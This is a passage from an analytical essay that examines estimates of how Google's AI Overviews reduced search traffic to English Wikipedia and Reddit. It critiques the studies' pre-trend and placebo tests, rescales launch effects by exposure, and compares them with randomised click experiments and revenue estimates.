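Zhang and colleagues ran the same kinds of tests on Reddit. They estimated the monthly change in the gap between ordinary and adult communities over the seven months before August 2024, and again over the four months before AI Overviews launched in the US.

| Outcome, per community per day | Pre-launch months used | Drift per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | January–July | +0.133 | 0.68 |
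| Comments | January–April | −0.193 | 0.74 |
| Commenters | January–July | −0.019 | 0.85 |
| Commenters | January–April | −0.375 | 0.03 |

The midpoints of the study's two periods are about 9.5 months apart. Over that time, the January–July drift in comments, taken at the upper end of its confidence interval, would produce a gain of 7.3 comments a day, or 58% of the published gain of 12.6. The same calculation for commenters gives a gain of 1.6, compared with the published 6.7, so the evidence for a gain is considerably stronger for commenters than for comments.

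The only test in the table that fails is for commenters from January to April, when ordinary communities were losing commenters relative to adult ones. The drift over all seven months is about zero, so this decline reversed before August. Zhang and colleagues infer from the decline that their estimate is a lower bound, which would hold if the decline had continued. But when a group dips before treatment and then recovers, the recovery looks like an effect, a pattern economists call *Ashenfelter's dip* after a study of job-training programmes. The dip here was probably small, since a drift of −0.375 over three months comes to about one commenter a day.

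Zhang and colleagues' event study uses July 2024 as the reference month, and every earlier coefficient is negative. The coefficients are significant only in May and June for comments, and from March to June for commenters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise towards July to early exposure in the US. But all US users had the feature throughout June, and June was still significantly below July, so something else probably raised July. The attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race both happened that month, and they would have added many comments to ordinary communities while leaving adult ones largely unaffected. As with the Wikipedia reference day, an unusually high July would push all the other coefficients down.

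The placebo tests used three dates: Reddit's licensing deal with Google, Google's March 2024 ranking update and Reddit's stock market listing on 21 March. Only one of the six estimates was significant, a fall of 0.8 commenters a day at the stock market listing, which fits the spring dip. Each test covers only 30 days on each side of the date, so a steady drift large enough to produce the full gain of 12.6 comments would show up as only 1.3. The standard errors are about 1, so the tests could easily miss such a drift.

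The sensitivity analysis gives a breakdown value of 0.30 for comments and 0.50 for commenters, again well below 1. These values may be too low if AI Overviews had already begun to affect American users, because the analysis would then count part of the product's effect as a pre-launch disturbance.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of content types is a triple difference. Communities built on discussion gained 9.9 more comments a day than posts-alone communities. A trend that changed all ordinary communities by the same number of comments would cancel out of that figure. But because AI Overviews can cite both types, the 9.9 measures only how much more the discussion communities gained. The 7.7 comments that the posts-alone communities gained could still come entirely from a trend.

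## From the launch estimate to the effect of the product

Suppose that parallel trends holds and that Google's launch reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by 5.45%. That figure is an average over all readers and searches, whether or not an AI answer appeared, so it doesn't measure the effect of seeing one. In 2024 most readers of English Wikipedia lived outside the United States, some used other search engines, and Google showed an AI answer on only a minority of searches.

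Researchers call this an *intent-to-treat effect*, the effect of making a product available to a group whether or not each member encounters it. The term comes from medical trials, which compare everyone assigned to a drug with everyone assigned to a placebo, including patients who never took their pills. Publishers and courts often want to know how many visits are lost when an answer appears. Dividing the estimate by the exposed share gives a rough figure, which can be checked against randomised experiments.

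### Undoing the dilution

Let $p$ be the share of English Wikipedia's search visits that come from readers in places with AI Overviews. Let $g$ be the share of those visits that arrive through Google, and $s$ the share of those that would start from a search showing an AI answer. If the answer removes a fraction $\theta$ of such visits and nothing else changes, then

$$\text{launch effect} = p \times g \times s \times \theta$$

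Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan supply rough values for the three shares. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, Google handles about 90% of searches, and AI Overviews appear on about 18% of Google searches. Dividing by one share at a time gives the following:

| Loss as a share of | Divide by | German comparison | French comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English search visits | | 5.45% | 4.82% |
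| Search visits from US readers | 0.40 | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| US visits through Google | 0.90 | 15.1% | 13.4% |
| US visits from Google searches that show an answer | 0.18 | 84% | 74% |

If the whole loss fell on American readers, AI Overviews removed about one in seven of their search visits to Wikipedia. The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that an AI answer removes around four in five of the visits Wikipedia would otherwise get.

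Americans were not the only readers exposed, however, because the October version's data also cover the international launches of August and October 2024. The study gives no traffic shares for the countries in those launches, so suppose that the August group supplies 20% of English search visits and the October group 15%. Each group counts only for the part of the eight months in which it had the feature:

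| Readers counted as exposed | Average exposed share, May–December | Implied loss among them |
|---|---|---|
| US, all eight months | 40.0% | 13.6% |
| US, from 15 May | 37.7% | 14.4% |
| US and the August countries | 49.1% | 11.1% |
| US, August and October countries | 53.1% | 10.3% |

Counting the later countries lowers the implied loss per exposed reader by about a quarter. If the August countries supplied only 10% of visits, the loss would be 11.5%. Exposure in the comparison edition has the opposite effect. About 10% of German Wikipedia's traffic comes from outside Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and if 3% came from exposed readers, the last figure in the table would rise to 10.9%.

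### When division gives the wrong answer

Dividing the launch estimate by the exposed share assumes that the launch had no effect on visits outside that share. If some Americans disliked the AI answers and moved to Bing, Wikipedia's Bing visits would rise, and the calculation would understate the loss on Google. If people who got used to AI answers stopped looking things up, Wikipedia would lose visits from searches that never took place. The calculation would attribute those losses to the searches that did show an answer, and overstate the effect of each answer.

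The 18% is also a share of all searches, but the calculation needs the share among searches that lead to Wikipedia. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pew Research Center data behind the figure, which cover the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made about 69,000 different Google searches, and the results pages for those searches were collected in April. Searches were more likely to produce an AI answer if they were longer, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "facebook" to reach Facebook rarely needs an AI answer and wasn't going to visit Wikipedia. So $s$ could be well above 18%, but nobody outside Google can measure it for 2024. Google doesn't publish the rules that decide when an AI answer appears, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

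Dividing by 0.40 also magnifies errors. In the previous section's example, different school holidays created a false loss of 1.9%, which becomes 4.8%. The 95% interval for the German comparison, 3.3% to 7.6%, becomes 8% to 19% of American search visits, and it doesn't account for lasting shifts in either edition's readership.

### Two randomised experiments

An experiment can measure $\theta$ directly. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) used a browser extension that deleted the AI Overview from Google's results page as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the participants in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure. A randomly chosen control group of 396 people saw Google as usual, 374 had the AI Overviews hidden, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode for every search.

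The extension also recorded which searches had an answer that it hid, so Agarwal and Sen can compare similar searches in the two groups. In the June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reports it, Google produced an answer on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.62 clicks on ordinary outside links when the answer was hidden and 0.37 when they could see it, which is the 39.8% fall given in the opening section. The share of searches that ended without such a click rose from 0.54 to 0.73. On searches that produced no answer, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension only hid answers.

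The loss came from answers at the top of the page. In the April draft, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when the answer was above all the other results, and did not change when it was lower down.

Adding up the April draft's totals for people who stayed the full two weeks, the control group, which had AI Overviews, made about 51 outside clicks each, and the group without them made about 60. The experiment's intent-to-treat effect is therefore a cut of about 15% in all outside clicks, compared with about 40% on the searches where an answer appeared.

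That 15% already includes any change in how often people search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change, but their estimate is imprecise. The group without AI answers made 5 fewer searches per person than the control group's 98, with a 95% interval from 22 fewer to 12 more. This doesn't rule out that AI answers make people search somewhat more, as Google maintains.

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues published a second experiment, with 1,100 people. They removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for one group and gave another group only AI Mode. According to Lazuk's summary in *Examining New Research* (2026), removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside click by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April draft. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, reads both experiments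 as finding about 40% fewer clicks on searches where an answer appears.

AI Mode alone cut the click-through rate by 18.8 points, reduced visits to Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites, and raised the use of competing search engines by 11.2 points. AI Mode is a much bigger change than AI Overviews, but the result shows that people switch engines when Google changes its results page, and this switching is one way division can fail.

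### Predicting Wikipedia's loss from the experiments

The formula also works in the other direction. If an answer removes 40% of clicks, the 2024 launch should have reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by

$$0.40 \times 0.90 \times 0.18 \times 0.40 = 2.6\%$$

Including the later countries makes the exposed share 53.1% and raises the prediction to 3.4%. The October estimates of 4.82% and 5.45% are 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the predictions.

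On a common basis, the Wikipedia estimate is larger than the experiment's. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe it as considerably smaller because they compare a loss across all English search visits with a loss on only those searches that showed an answer. They suggest that Wikipedia may lose less than other sites or that the volunteers were unusual, but the difference that needs explaining is in the opposite direction.

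If Google had shown an answer on every American search, the same formula with a 40% loss per search would give a fall in English search visits of 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 14.4%. This is a ceiling, and two of the Wikipedia study's estimates exceed it. The October comparison with Japanese gives 16.53%, and the April headline was a 15% fall in all page views, which should fall by less than search visits. Both used data that ended before the August launches, so launches in later countries can't explain the excess. The ceiling would rise to 17% if each answer removed 47% of clicks, as the April draft found for answers at the top of the page, but that still assumes an answer on every search. Neither estimate can be right unless AI answers reduced visits to Wikipedia much more than visits to other sites.

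### What could explain the gap

The October estimate against German matches a 40% loss per answer if 29% of the searches that lead to Wikipedia showed an AI answer, or 38% if only Americans had the feature. Factual questions could plausibly reach those rates. Google accepts in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that quick factual questions, such as the date of the next full moon, may end without a click. PPC Land reports that 71% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were informational, and that the loss of clicks was clear only among them. If all AI answers went to informational searches, the 18% would become 25% among those searches. The predicted loss would then be 3.7%, or 4.8% with the later countries, which is close to the October estimates.

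Changes over time widen the gap again. The 18% comes from spring 2025, after the study window had ended. Liu cites Similarweb figures that put AI Overviews on 15% of American searches in mid-2025 and 43% a year later. Google had also cut back the answers in late May 2024, so the true rate that summer may have been nearer 10%. In that case, the predicted loss from the original calculation is 1.4%, or 1.9% with the later countries. Each answer may also have removed fewer clicks in 2024 than in 2026. Ahrefs, which sells search data, did not use random assignment, but it put the loss for top-ranked pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

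The experiment's participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 who started the screening survey, 1,065 ended up in the study, fewer than the roughly 1,500 planned in the experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). All used Chrome on a desktop computer. Hiding the answers added 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest, so a sample of AI enthusiasts would exaggerate the clicks lost to AI answers. But hiding the answers added 0.32 clicks among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger ones, and Prolific users are younger than the average American adult, so their age would lead the study to understate the loss. Phones are a larger unknown. An AI answer fills more of a small screen, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show no sources until the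 user asks for more.

The Wikipedia estimate could also be too high. Removing the 1.9% false loss in the school-holiday example would lower it to 3.6%, almost exactly the prediction with the later countries. OpenAI's search product is a less likely cause of an overestimate. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT Search opened to paying users on 31 October 2024 and to free users on 16 December, inside the study window. Even if the full 9.4% fall in ordinary searches that Shi and colleagues linked to wider access had affected every American reader and no German reader in November and December, it would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. Most of that would cancel out, because ChatGPT Search opened in Germany at the same time.

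Under these assumptions, the predicted losses range from 1.4% to 4.8%. A loss of about 5% is therefore possible, but only if AI answers were unusually common on the searches that lead to Wikipedia. The experiments are more consistent with a loss of 2% to 4%.

### What each design can measure

The two designs measure slightly different things, so they could disagree even if both were unbiased. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from people who had been seeing them for about 20 months. Two weeks without them probably didn't restore old habits, such as scrolling down for the Wikipedia link. Someone who had stopped searching for quick facts, or had started asking a chatbot instead, would appear to behave the same in both groups, so the experiment would miss that part of the loss.

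A difference-in-differences estimate from Wikipedia's traffic includes the effect of the habit, provided the habit formed within eight months. It also covers phones, people who would never install a researcher's extension, and anything Google changed for everyone at the same time as the launch, such as where it placed ordinary links. But it relies on the parallel trends assumption, which the experiment doesn't need.

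Google's new opt-out won't let researchers derive the effect of the product from the launch estimate. Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to withdraw from AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search, but Google still shows the AI answer above the site's link, using other sources. Comparing a site's traffic before and after it withdraws would therefore show how being cited affects its traffic, but not how much traffic it loses to AI answers. There are also few sites that have withdrawn to study. Liu found that a week after the opt-out opened, more than 99.5% of nearly 15,000 sites that block AI crawlers were still appearing in AI answers.

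### From a percentage to visits and money

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan convert their estimates into visits in three steps. They average the German and French coefficients, which gives −0.0527, or a loss of 5.14%. They then take the actual search traffic to the sampled English articles after the launch, about 1.852 billion visits a month. That traffic is what remained after the loss, so they work back to what it would have been:

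$$1.852 \text{ billion} \times \left(e^{0.0527} - 1\right) \approx 100 \text{ million visits a month}$$

Taking 5.14% of 1.852 billion instead would give 95 million, because the percentage applies to the traffic Wikipedia would have had without AI Overviews.

Any error in the percentage carries over to the 100 million. The German comparison alone gives 103 million, with a 95% interval from 60 million to 146 million. If differing school holidays caused a false loss of 1.9%, the estimate falls to 67 million. The 100 million also covers only the articles in the sample, so the total for English Wikipedia would be larger if other articles lost visits too.

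Multiplying the monthly estimate by 12 gives the 1.2 billion visits a year that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan offer as an illustration. This assumes the effect stayed constant, but the share of searches with an AI answer more than doubled afterwards. With AI answers on 43% of searches, the calculation that gave a 2.6% loss for 2024 gives a 6.2% loss from American readers alone.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so the revenue figures are for a hypothetical site with the same traffic and ordinary ads. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume 5.22 ad slots per page, of which advertisers fill 75% to 90%, at a price of $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads shown. The publisher keeps 70% of the revenue. That comes to $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views, or $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month for 100 million lost monthly visits.

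This range reflects only the uncertainty about advertising. Combining it with the interval for visits gives a range of $0.5 million to $4.5 million. Both ranges count each lost visit as one lost page view and leave out subscriptions. Lost clicks between articles, discussed in the section on measuring traffic, could make the revenue loss up to two-thirds larger.

Other publishers shouldn't apply the 5.45% to their own traffic, because it reflects Wikipedia's mix of readers in 2024. Suppose a site has only American readers and gets 60% of its visits from search. If AI answers appear on 43% of searches and reduce clicks on those searches by 40%, the site should expect to lose 0.90 × 0.43 × 0.40, or about 15%, of its search visits and 9% of all its visits. Applying Wikipedia's percentage to its search visits would give a loss of only about 3% of all visits. A site that people mostly find by typing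 its name into Google would probably lose much less than 9%, since AI answers seem to have little effect on such searches.
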